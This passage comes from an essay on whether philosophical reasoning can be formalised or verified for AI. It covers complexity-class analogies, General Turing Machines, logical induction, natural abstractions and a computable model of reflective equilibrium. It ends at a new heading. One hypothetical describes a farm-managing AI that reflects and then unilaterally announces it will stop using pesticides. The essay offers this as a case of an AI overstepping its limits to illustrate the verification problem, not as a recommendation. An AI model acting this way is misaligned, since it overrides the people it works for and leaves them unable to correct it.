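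Dai replied that people can already do philosophy, though slowly, so the comparison with walking doesn't show how hard philosophy would be to automate. He also thought that a class of problems can be easier to understand than a hard problem within it. For example, a programmer with a good decision theory could build an AI that solves a decision problem the programmer could never analyse. That seems right, but somebody first has to do the philosophical work of finding that decision theory.

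### Proofs, games and endless debate

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One example is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 100. Finding a factor may take many attempts, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer by multiplying them to get 8,051.

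Dai compared mathematics to NP. Finding a proof may take centuries, but a proof ends the debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. The comparison works best for statements that have proofs of manageable length, since some statements have no proof from a given set of axioms.

Other questions need more rounds. Suppose two people disagree about whether White can force checkmate in three moves. No single line of play proves that White can, because Black might reply differently. But they can take turns, one naming White's moves and the other Black's best replies, until a referee who knows the rules can look at the board. White can force mate if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, there is a third move that gives mate. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every", and questions with this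 structure make up the polynomial hierarchy in computer science. A well-known proposal in AI safety uses the same idea by having two AIs argue before a human judge.

Dai suggested that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every philosophical problem. One commenter gave the plausible reason that philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps. Each step in a mathematical proof follows an accepted rule, so checking it takes a small, roughly constant amount of time. But any step in a philosophical argument might face an objection nobody has thought of yet, and so might the objection. The rules of chess determine which replies are legal, whereas philosophers may have to argue about whether a reply is allowed. This could happen if someone argues that Anna can't be both of her copies and an opponent replies that two people had shared her body all along.

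The commenter added that philosophers can still make progress if they are good at predicting which arguments will hold up. A philosophical question becomes mathematical when they find suitable axioms for it, or scientific when they find a reliable test. The commenter left open whether all philosophical questions will eventually become mathematical or scientific.

Another commenter thought Dai had overrated the difficulty, because philosophers only need to find methods, not solve the hardest problem in every field themselves. This makes the work easier, but people also have to judge the methods. They have argued for decades about Newcomb's problem, which is a dispute over which method of making decisions is right.

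The comparison with complexity classes is only an analogy, because nobody has defined the set of philosophical problems precisely enough to prove anything about it. It also assumes that each question has a right answer. If each question does, the comparison describes how long people may have to argue, but it doesn't explain how the referee can recognise a good argument.

### A machine that may change its answer

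A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Normally it gives its answer and halts. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines a more permissive version, the General Turing Machine, which can change what it has already printed and may run forever. Its output converges to an answer *x* if, for every *n*, there is a time *t*ₙ after which the first *n* symbols of the output match those of *x* and no longer change. The time *t*ₙ does not have to be computable.

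This allows the machine to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can finish with the correct answer in every case. A General Turing Machine begins by printing "does not halt". It then runs the given program and changes the answer to "halts" if the program halts. The machine therefore changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct.

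Suppose a program searches for a fifth power equal to the sum of four smaller fifth powers, and halts if it finds one. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that none exists. The machine prints "does not halt" and keeps that answer while the program tries every fifth power up to 143⁵. The program then finds that 144⁵ = 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ and halts, and the machine corrects its answer.

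A second copy of the machine is given a program that looks for a cube equal to the sum of two smaller cubes. There are none, so "does not halt" is correct from the start. Until the fifth-power program halts, both displays look the same. Someone who sees only the displays can't tell which answer will change, and no amount of waiting will show that the answer for the cubes is final. People know that the cube program will run forever because mathematicians proved it.

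Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this. People keep changing their minds as new arguments come in, and they never really know when they have reached the right answer. A commenter said that philosophers agreed for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. The commenter didn't apply this example to the machine, but someone watching its display in 1900 would have had good reason to think that answer was final.

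Anyone who reads the rules of the machine for the halting problem can see that it will settle on the truth, but philosophy has no such guarantee. Other General Turing Machines keep changing their answers forever, as Segal thinks philosophical inquiry does. Convergence doesn't guarantee truth either, since a machine that gives the same answer to every question also converges, and so would a civilization that stopped arguing because it had lost interest. So Dai's comparison is encouraging only if philosophy eventually settles on the right answers, and he offers no proof that it will settle or that its answers will be right.

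Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine in every case whether such a process will ever settle. Suppose there were a tester, itself a General Turing Machine, whose answer about any machine eventually became correct. Someone could then build a second machine that takes a description of any machine and tracks the tester's answer about what that machine does when given its own description. The second machine leaves its output alone while the answer is "it flickers" and keeps changing its output while the answer is "it settles". When the second machine is given its own description, it flickers if the tester's final answer is that it settles, and settles if the final answer is that it flickers, so the tester is wrong in both cases.

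The theorem rules out only a test that works for every machine. Someone who could write down a particular way of doing philosophy might still prove that it settles.

Dai also argued that if such a machine were your only means of solving some very important problems, you would try to find out how it works and make copies, or protect it if you couldn't. For philosophy, protection might mean an agreement to stop technological progress, or AIs that take their goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual world. You might also train a machine learning system to imitate the machine's visible behavior, but you would have no good way of knowing whether the imitation would converge to the same answers.

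### Proposing, judging and changing one's mind

To show what an imitation would have to capture, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B:** evaluate the ones that people have already proposed.
- **C:** in response to past arguments, update a hidden state that changes how one does A and B.

Let *h* be the thinker's hidden state. A produces an argument *a* with probability P(*a* | *h*), B gives it a score that depends on *a* and *h*, and C replaces *h* with a new state. For example, a moral philosopher might read about the experiments in which the order of trolley cases affected people's judgements. Afterwards, she proposes fewer arguments that rest on a single case and finds such arguments less convincing, though her published papers may never mention the change.

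Only B looks like something a machine could learn from data, since philosophers leave little record of A and nobody can observe C. Dai wrote only that it is "tempting to think" that approximating B isn't too difficult, and that a standard search program could then look for the arguments with the highest scores. He thought this had some chance of working out well, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident, without understanding metaphilosophy better, that leaving out A and C wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

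A made-up example shows the danger of leaving out A. Suppose that a learned judge agrees with careful humans about 999 arguments in every 1,000, and that a program searches a million arguments for the ones the judge scores highest. The judge will get about a thousand wrong, and the program will tend to pick bad arguments that the judge greatly overrates. The real error rate would probably be higher, because the judge learned from arguments that humans thought of, and many of the million would be ones that no human would ever think of. Dai mentioned that developers could take precautions against this kind of failure.

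Without C, the judge's standards would stay fixed. A system trained on everything philosophers wrote before 1963 would keep giving high marks to arguments that treat knowledge as justified true belief, however many counterexamples it met, such as a person who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time.

B may also be harder to learn than it looks, because of order effects like those that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. A record of philosophers' verdicts mixes ones they reached in different states of mind, and mostly leaves out which state went with which verdict.

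The model also has no criterion for which changes to the hidden state are improvements, so it fits a crank as well as it fits a careful thinker. A philosopher's state changes when she understands a good objection, but also when she gets tired or is swayed by a charismatic teacher.

### Beliefs as prices in a market

Mathematicians have described exactly one narrower kind of reasoning: how to hold sensible beliefs about logical and mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory can't handle this. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as any statement it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

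Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, instead treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices. For every sentence in a formal language there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means that the reasoner considers the sentence 70 percent likely. Their definition has four parts:

- A market is a sequence of price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day, that a computer can generate.
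- A deductive process is a theorem prover that publishes a growing list of proved sentences.
- A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell each day. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that can work out their strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- A trader exploits the market if their possible losses have a limit and their possible gains don't, counting every possibility that is consistent with what the prover has published by each day.

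A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the prover publishes a proof on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless, given what has been proved so far. On day 10 they own ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. After that they gain 50 cents a day forever, although they could never have lost more than $4.50. So this market fails the criterion. A market that charged 50 cents for a month and then corrected itself could still pass, because the criterion allows mistakes that eventually stop.

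Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate a market of this kind for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines a list of the efficient traders into a single trader, adding more of them each day and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader makes almost nothing.

For such prices to exist, traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. The sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would not balance at any price, whereas a trader who switches gradually must pass through a price at which they neither buy nor sell.

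Many attractive properties follow. The price of each sentence eventually settles, because if it kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, then the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. The market also fixes a defect of the machine in Dai's 2010 example, which gave zero weight to anything that no program can compute. In the limit, the market gives some of these possibilities a positive probability.

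A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists twelve features that a good reasoner about logical claims should have. The researchers designed for only two, that a computer can run the method and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that they found something important and didn't just write a rule to fit each intuition. However, they think the criterion that traders can't exploit the reasoner covers only part of what good reasoning about logic involves.

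The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. It also shares the main drawback of a General Turing Machine, that nobody can say in general when to trust it. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin at some point after the deadline. A computer could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and for such a price at the same time. But logicians have shown that no program can do this, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

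### Whether such a market could do philosophy

In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu called errors that a reasoner may fail to escape "epistemic pits". He argued that a reasoner avoids being stuck in one forever if and only if it satisfies the criterion. His reasoning was roughly that any permanent pit shows up as a pattern in the prices from which some trader could profit forever. This would turn the vague question of whether a mind will eventually escape its errors into a mathematical one.

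Zhu didn't expect anyone to build an AI around the market algorithm. He thought it mattered mainly because it shows that the criterion can be met. A real AI might meet it while consisting of neural networks that nobody can read, and he hoped researchers could prove such things about it. Another participant thought this put too much weight on proof. This person saw the research as a way to find out what good reasoning is, which developers need to understand just as rocket engineers need calculus and orbital mechanics, even if they never prove that the rocket will work.

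Dai objected that this research helps make an AI more rational in general, but not better at philosophy. The definition of the market gives his objection considerable support. Traders can profit only from errors that the prover, or logic applied to what it has published, will expose. Suppose the prover's axioms are consistent but one of them is false. The price of the false axiom will rise to $1 and stay there, and anyone who bets against it will lose money. This market satisfies the criterion but is permanently wrong about that axiom. So Zhu's claim is true at best of errors that the prover can reveal, and not of errors in the prover's own axioms. One reply to Zhu described philosophy as circular because it has no foundations that everyone accepts, which suggests that philosophers spend much of their time on errors in their starting assumptions.

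Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and the market's price for them settles strictly between $0 and $1. That may be a sensible price for a bet, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to adopt the sentence as a new axiom. The criterion also doesn't cover patterns that only inefficient traders could find. And it allows an error to last for any finite time, so a successor could satisfy it while being wrong for ten thousand years about whether digital minds suffer.

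Most philosophical questions aren't stated in a formal language. Before the market could price "Anna survives", somebody would have to define "survives", which is most of the difficulty.

In his account of philosophy, Zhu treats a list of desirable features, like the one Garrabrant and colleagues drew up, as data, and their criterion as a hypothesis that fits most of the data. On this view, Garrabrant and colleagues were doing philosophy when they decided which features mattered and thought of a single rule to explain them, and their market does neither.

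### Finding where to divide a subject

In an essay for AI Impacts, Thane Ruthenis tries to describe how people find the right concepts in the first place. He thinks the core of philosophical reasoning is deriving an ontology, by which he means a set of concepts that divides a subject into parts people can study separately. A good ontology has few concepts, gives accurate predictions and covers the whole subject. The theory of phlogiston failed the last test. It explained burning as the release of a substance, but the substance had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn.

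He builds on John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions". Let L₁, …, Lₙ be detailed facts about something and let H be a high-level description of it. H is a good description if, once you know it, the details tell you almost nothing more about one another:

P(L₁, …, Lₙ | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

The swapped coins from Dai's example about priors illustrate this. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and you toss it twice. The chance that the second toss lands heads is 75 percent. If you learn that the first landed heads, the chance rises to about 83 percent, because the coin is now more likely to be the two-headed one. But once you know which coin it is, learning the result of the first toss doesn't change your estimate for the second. "Which coin is in use" is therefore the H that a gambler needs, and the machine with a prior over single coins could never form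 that concept.

Ruthenis distinguishes finding H from using it. Engineers who work out how a fault in a nuclear reactor would affect energy policy may need great skill, but they already have the concepts of reactors, faults and policies. Finding new concepts is harder because it means searching through possible ways of dividing things up. This would explain why subjects such as physics split off from philosophy, because once somebody has found good concepts for a subject, specialists can study it without worrying about everything else. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* had made a similar point more harshly, saying that philosophers are good at slicing big questions into pieces for scientists but terrible at answering them.

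If Wentworth is right, all efficient minds that study the same part of the world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, whatever their goals. That would help people who want a successor to understand them. Ruthenis cites findings that neural networks tend to converge on similar abstractions. These findings support the idea for the kinds of things those networks model, but they are weaker evidence about concepts such as justice.

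The essay leaves the search mostly unexplained. Ruthenis thinks it involves trying many half-random divisions and discarding the bad ones. He points out that people must also have shortcuts, or they would never finish, but he doesn't know what the shortcuts are. How a thinker decides which facts to include in L before looking for H is also an open question, though he suggests simply searching for collections of facts that have an interesting H.

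Some philosophical questions seem to fall outside the account. In ordinary life, "Anna" is an excellent high-level description because it explains why a certain face, childhood and set of promises go together. After the machine has made its copies, the descriptions "the woman in Berlin" and "the woman in Lima" are enough to predict everything either woman will do. Whether one of them is really Anna makes no difference to any prediction, so Ruthenis's standard can't favour one answer over another. Carnap would have taken this as a sign that there is nothing to find out, but people deciding whether to step into the machine may think there is.

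Ethics raises a similar problem. Ruthenis thinks that moral philosophers look for general principles behind people's feelings about particular cases, much as people form the concept of a tree by seeing many trees. But he grants that they also choose which feelings to count, and may leave out violent impulses or the values of violent criminals. He treats this as a decision about what data to include before the usual search for concepts begins. That decision may settle most of the moral disagreement. Two people could follow the rest of the procedure perfectly and still end up with very different moralities if only one of them counted the feelings of insects.

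## Reflective equilibrium as a specification of the method

Moral philosophers have a standard procedure for deciding which judgements to keep and which to give up. They adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit each other, a state called reflective equilibrium. The method is popular well beyond ethics. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, joke that philosophers should mention it whenever a funding agency asks about their research method. A few philosophers regard it as the method of philosophy as a whole. If they are right, anyone who hopes to write philosophy down as a program should start with reflective equilibrium.

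Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) to explain what justifies a rule of inference. In his view, people are right to trust a rule if it fits the inferences they accept, and right to trust an inference if it fits their rules. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they don't want to change. Goodman knew this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

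John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people to begin with considered judgements, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also allowed them to discard judgements they felt unsure about. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which proposes the method for aligning language models, adopts similar filters.

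These filters are open to objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* imagines someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint pull toward equality. Because the person is unsure of that feeling, Rawls's filter would remove it, even though it is the one feeling that might have led them to better principles. Excluding judgements that people make when they are upset may also beg a moral question, since anger is sometimes how people notice an injustice.

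### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Suppose Nadia believes that dogs and pigs matter morally and that insects don't. To reach a narrow equilibrium, she looks for principles that match these beliefs and makes only minor changes to the beliefs. To reach a wide equilibrium, which Rawls preferred and Norman Daniels worked out in more detail, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other subjects, such as biology's account of which animals can suffer. Any of these may lead her to give up a belief she started with.

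New knowledge can overturn a principle even if nobody's basic values change. A principle of British law barred courts from trying a person twice for the same offence. Brun and colleagues describe work by Manuel Cordes, who argues that people turned against this principle because DNA testing made it seem wrong to let some old verdicts stand.

Daniels required background theories to have some support of their own. If Nadia believes that insects can't suffer only because she is sure they don't matter, her theory about suffering adds nothing to her case.

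Ideally, a person seeking reflective equilibrium would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Nobody can do this, and Rawls compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals.

These instructions are too loose for somebody else to carry out, because they don't specify whether Nadia should change the principle or the belief when the two conflict, how much weight to give a theory's simplicity, or when she may stop. Critics, including Williamson, have complained that the method amounts to little more than considering all your reasons and doing what seems best. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, avoid the word "method" because they don't want to suggest that reflective equilibrium offers a recipe. They think the process may be a way of reconstructing, afterwards, how someone could have reached their position. Carlsmith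 thinks philosophers use this back-and-forth to extend concepts to new cases, but notes that they can disagree about which way of fitting everything together to endorse.

### A model that a computer can run

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote down a version that leaves nothing to the user's discretion once the inputs are in place. It has these parts:

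- The topic is a fixed pool of sentences, which contains the negation of every sentence in it. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which.
- The commitments, C, are the sentences the person accepts. They may not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict each other in less obvious ways. C₀ stands for the commitments the person starts with.
- The theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

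A score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

Z = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

The three weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. Let N be the number of sentences in the pool, counting each sentence and its negation as one.

- Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments: A = 1 − (a/N)². To find a, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view.
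- Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- Faithfulness measures how far the person has kept to their starting point: F = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of starting commitments they have dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The person begins with C₀ and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. They then hold that theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score, and alternate between the two steps until neither changes anything. The person breaks ties by keeping the current option if it is among the best, and otherwise picking at random. The process always stops, because no step lowers the score and a finite pool allows only finitely many combinations.

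When the process stops, Beisbart and colleagues call the result a full equilibrium only if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher score and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

### Nadia and the insects

Nadia's pool contains "dogs matter", "pigs matter", "insects matter" and the principle "everything that can suffer matters", along with their negations, so N is 4. If all three kinds of animal can suffer, as we assume here, the principle implies that all three matter. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples.

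If Nadia adopts the principle as her whole theory, it contradicts her belief about insects, which adds a penalty of 1, and she hasn't yet accepted the principle as a commitment, which adds 0.3. So A = 1 − (1.3/4)² ≈ 0.894. S is 1 because she has only one principle, and F is 1 because she hasn't changed any commitments. The score is 0.35 × 0.894 + 0.55 + 0.10 ≈ 0.963.

She could instead use her three beliefs as three separate principles. That theory fits her commitments almost perfectly (A ≈ 0.994), but S falls to 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 and the score to about 0.861. No other theory scores higher than the single principle, so she adopts it.

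Next, she reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts the principle but still denies that insects matter, A is 0.9375 and the score is about 0.978. If she changes her mind about insects, A rises to 1 and F falls to 0.9375, for a score of about 0.994. The second score is higher, so she changes her mind. Further steps change nothing, and she has reached a full equilibrium.

She would have ended up elsewhere with other weights:

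| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Final theory | Does she think insects matter? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Everything that can suffer matters | Yes | 0.994 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.45 | Everything that can suffer matters | No | 0.978 |
| 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | Dogs matter; pigs matter; insects don't | No | 0.975 |

In the second row, Nadia accepts a principle and also denies something that follows from it. This combination scores highest on the formula of those available, but it is plainly not an equilibrium. In the third row, her theory fits her commitments exactly, but with that row's weights the contradictory position from the second row would score slightly higher, at 0.978. She can't get there because the rules don't let her change her theory and her commitments at the same time.

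The example also shows that the formula always gives a theory with a single principle the top score for systematicity, so "dogs matter" is rated as systematic as "everything that can suffer matters". The *Summary* of a later technical report on the model lists this as a shortcoming. None of the several replacements discussed in the report has all six features that seem desirable in such a measure.

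### How often the process succeeds

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on a network of seven sentences, two of which were rival principles that each implied several of the others. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95 percent ended at a combination at least as good as any other, and 75 percent of those (about 71 percent of all runs) were full equilibria. When they instead varied the weights at random and used four chosen sets of starting commitments, the corresponding figures were 88, 65 and about 57 percent.

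The later report tested the original model and three variants on many randomly generated networks of six to nine sentences, across a wide range of weights, and the results were less encouraging. According to its chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, 76 percent of the original model's end points had the highest possible score, and the process found only 49 percent of the combinations with that score. The share of full equilibria was "rather low" in all four versions. The chapter *Consistency* shows that in about a quarter of the highest-scoring combinations the commitments contradicted each other, as Nadia's do in the second row.

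Performance depended heavily on the weights. In two variants, the penalties grow in proportion to the number of mismatches. If account has more weight than faithfulness in these variants, the best combinations always have a theory that fits the commitments exactly. If faithfulness has more weight, the person never gives up a starting commitment. So when the two weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can determine whether the person gives up any starting commitments.

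The number of possible sets of commitments is another difficulty. A reconstruction of one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's papers on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each, which gives 3²⁵, roughly 850 billion, sets to compare in a single step. Two of the variants avoid this by changing one sentence at a time, which is also closer to what people do. But only 33 and 45 percent of their end points had the highest possible score, and the share fell as the pool grew. Random networks may not resemble real philosophical debates, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often philosophers succeed. They do show that following the rules correctly doesn't guarantee the best result, even on very small problems.

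### Whether people would end up agreeing

Even a single person can reach different equilibria from the same starting point. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, the starting commitments support two rival principles equally well, and the person picks one at random.

People who start from different commitments agree much less often. Andreas Freivogel simulated this with the same model, and Brun and colleagues report that pairs of people seldom reached the same position. But their positions moved closer together and were compatible more often than at the start. There were far fewer equilibria than possible starting points, so the method doesn't justify just anything.

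In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one. In later work they let people see how others had classified a case and use this to break ties. Groups that communicated more were more likely to agree. Communication therefore helps if the aim is a shared policy, but agreement is weaker evidence that a view is right when people follow precedent than when they reach the view separately.

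Beisbart and Brun don't think disagreement discredits the method. People with different evidence can be justified in believing different things. Physicists face a similar situation with rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, each of which does better by some standards and worse by others. This is a reasonable defence of the people who disagree, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose which of their equilibria to build into a machine.

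### Tidying up prejudice

Suppose Nadia's neighbour starts out believing that dogs, pigs and insects don't matter, and suppose the pool also contains the principle "only humans matter". With the first set of weights, he adopts that principle and scores exactly 1. Nadia scores lower because she had to change her mind about something.

Critics have made this kind of objection since the early 1970s. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that moral intuitions often come from prejudice, religious education and unexamined dogma, and that people who start from different intuitions may reach different equilibria. Richard Brandt complained that the method seems to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reaching reflective equilibrium isn't enough to justify a view if there is a truth about the matter. They also argued that Rawls's filters don't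 solve the problem, since a person can be calm, informed, impartial and confident without having good grounds for their beliefs.

Beisbart and Brun reply that no account of justification can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. They also think critics underestimate how much people have to revise their beliefs. A simple theory rarely fits everything someone believes, so the demand for systematic principles gives people reason to revise even beliefs that don't contradict each other.

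Wide equilibrium adds pressure to revise judgments because they must also fit background theories. For example, many people feel that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row, and a person could find a principle to match this feeling. But if they also accept probability theory, they have to give up the feeling. A background theory might similarly show that a certain kind of intuition is unreliable. This works well for the coin because probability theory bears directly on the mistake. But Nadia's neighbour could accept everything biologists know about pain in dogs and still hold that only humans matter.

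The third reply is that some commitments must be credible independently of how well they fit with the others. Goodman thought that coherence could increase credibility but not create it. For example, a detective might have ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses who have never spoken to each other. Each witness names the culprit 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. One witness's testimony raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 10 percent to 40 percent. If both witnesses name the same suspect, the probability rises to 80 percent. But if they are guessing at random, their agreement leaves it at 10 percent.

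So a set of weakly credible judgements can strongly support a theory if they fit together. But the calculation requires independent witnesses, and moral beliefs that come from the same upbringing are more like witnesses who rehearsed their story together. Beisbart and Brun leave it to theories of perception, memory and intuition to establish which commitments are credible. They assume that ordinary people can tell to some degree, as anyone who isn't a sceptic must, and they leave open how much credibility is needed. A developer can't assume that a machine can tell which commitments are credible, because its starting commitments come from whatever data and training it happened to get.

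Beisbart and Brun also give up the claim that justification by reflective equilibrium has to make beliefs more likely to be true, which many people would want to keep. They think the method provides the kind of justification people need to understand a subject. Their position suits someone who thinks philosophy aims at understanding, but on the truth-tracking view it concedes the main point to Kelly and McGrath.

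### Who sets the weights and lists the arguments

Beisbart and colleagues don't recommend any particular weights, although Nadia's conclusion depends on them. They suggest three ways to settle the weights. Philosophers might find that one narrow range produces the results they expect of the method, the right weights might depend on the topic, or people might be free to choose their own. With the last option, we could use the model to describe almost anyone's reasoning, but we would learn little from it about how to reason. The first option requires philosophers to recognise sensible results before they choose the weights.

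The model clarified the old dispute about whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative. The answer depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, so Beisbart and colleagues consider much of the earlier debate premature. Some weight seems necessary, because otherwise a person could reach equilibrium by picking any neat theory and adopting whatever it implies, even if the theory no longer had anything to do with the original question.

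The list of arguments matters just as much. Suppose Nadia's pool stays the same but insects can't suffer, so the principle implies nothing about them. With the first set of weights, she still adopts the principle and keeps her beliefs about dogs and pigs, but she ends up with no view on insects. Nothing contradicts her old belief that they don't matter. She drops it only because her theory doesn't explain it. So whether she ends up thinking that insects matter or having no view depends on whether they can suffer, which somebody must decide before the process begins.

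Beisbart and colleagues reply that the list can include arguments that are valid only given certain background theories. Their model, which currently describes a narrow equilibrium, would then describe a wide one. They also suggest that the model could allow arguments that make a conclusion probable without proving it. These changes would make the model more realistic, but people would still have to justify the background theories. Beisbart and Brun expect them to do this by seeking a reflective equilibrium about those theories too, which makes the whole task far larger than any of the simulations.

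### What a programmer would still have to supply

The model gives a programmer exact rules for comparing positions, revising them and deciding when to stop. Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts, and the model covers the evaluation of ideas that are already available. It cannot propose new ideas, and it can learn from past arguments only in a very limited way, because the weights stay fixed even when a person's commitments and theory change.

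A self-correcting mind would sometimes need to change the weights as well. If Nadia gives simplicity too much weight, the process can't show her this, because she uses the same weights to judge every change. The coin machine had the same problem with its prior. In the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of reflective equilibrium, one of the most detailed, people also have to justify the standards they use to judge commitments. Programming this would require a rule for revising the weights, and that rule would presumably have weights of its own.

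It is also unclear whether a mind has to go through the process. Beisbart and colleagues mostly treat the adjustments as a means of reaching a good position. On that view, a fast computer could search all the combinations and adopt the best one immediately. But if following the process is part of what justifies the result, a machine that skipped it would not be entitled to its commitments, even though they were the right ones.

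The fixed pool guarantees that the process will stop, but it also leaves out much of what philosophers do, such as thinking of new cases. Before anyone thought of cases like the stopped clock, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would have fitted every example in the pool, so the process would have stopped at once with an excellent score.

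## Whether a mind's capacity to reflect can be checked without a theory of philosophy

Neither the computational descriptions nor reflective equilibrium gives a programmer a full specification of philosophical reasoning. Perhaps people don't need one. They could build a mind by whatever means work, watch how it revises its beliefs and values, and trust it if it revises them well. Dai's posts contain most of an argument that nobody can do this yet:

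1. Self-correction is worth having only if the changes are mostly improvements.
2. In philosophy, there is no ground truth against which to test whether a change is an improvement.
3. Any other test presupposes a standard of good philosophy.
4. Nobody has a justified standard of good philosophy.
5. So nobody can verify that a mind reflects well.

Suppose an AI manages a country's farms. After a year of reflection, it announces that insects matter morally and that it will stop using pesticides. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* would rather have an AI that can't do philosophy at all, for fear of conclusions like this. Nobody can look up whether the AI's new view is a correction or a mistake. A panel of philosophers could grade its reasoning, but the grade would only be as good as the panel's idea of good reasoning. Engineers could check whether the new view fits the AI's other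 beliefs better than the old one did, but a better fit wouldn't show that the view is right, since Nadia's neighbour achieved a perfect fit by holding that only humans matter.

The second premise is a little too strong. If the AI contradicts itself, makes mistakes about insect biology, or changes its verdict when someone reorders the same cases, observers can tell that something is wrong without a theory of philosophy. But such tests can only expose bad reasoners, because a mind could pass all of them and still reach the wrong conclusion about insects.

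The fourth premise depends on what "justified" means. Philosophers have many standards, such as Williamson's fit, simplicity and strength, and it is reasonable to give them some weight. But none has enough support for people to rely on it when a mind they don't understand reaches a conclusion they don't like.

### How strong the conclusion is

A claim is unverified if nobody has checked it. It is unverifiable for now if no known method could check it, and unverifiable in principle if no possible method could. People easily mistake "for now" for "in principle". In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, scientists were working it out from starlight.

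The premises support "unverifiable for now". "Unverified" would be too weak, because it suggests that someone only has to run the tests, and by the third premise the available tests assume what they are supposed to establish. The premises don't support the stronger claim "unverifiable in principle", which would also require that nobody could ever justify a standard of good philosophy. Showing that would itself be a great deal of progress in metaphilosophy. Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't show it, since it only rules out a single test that works for every machine.

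The conclusion also concerns verification, which requires more than some evidence. People may have decent reasons to think one mind reflects better than another without being able to establish that either reflects well.

### Problems nobody has thought to test

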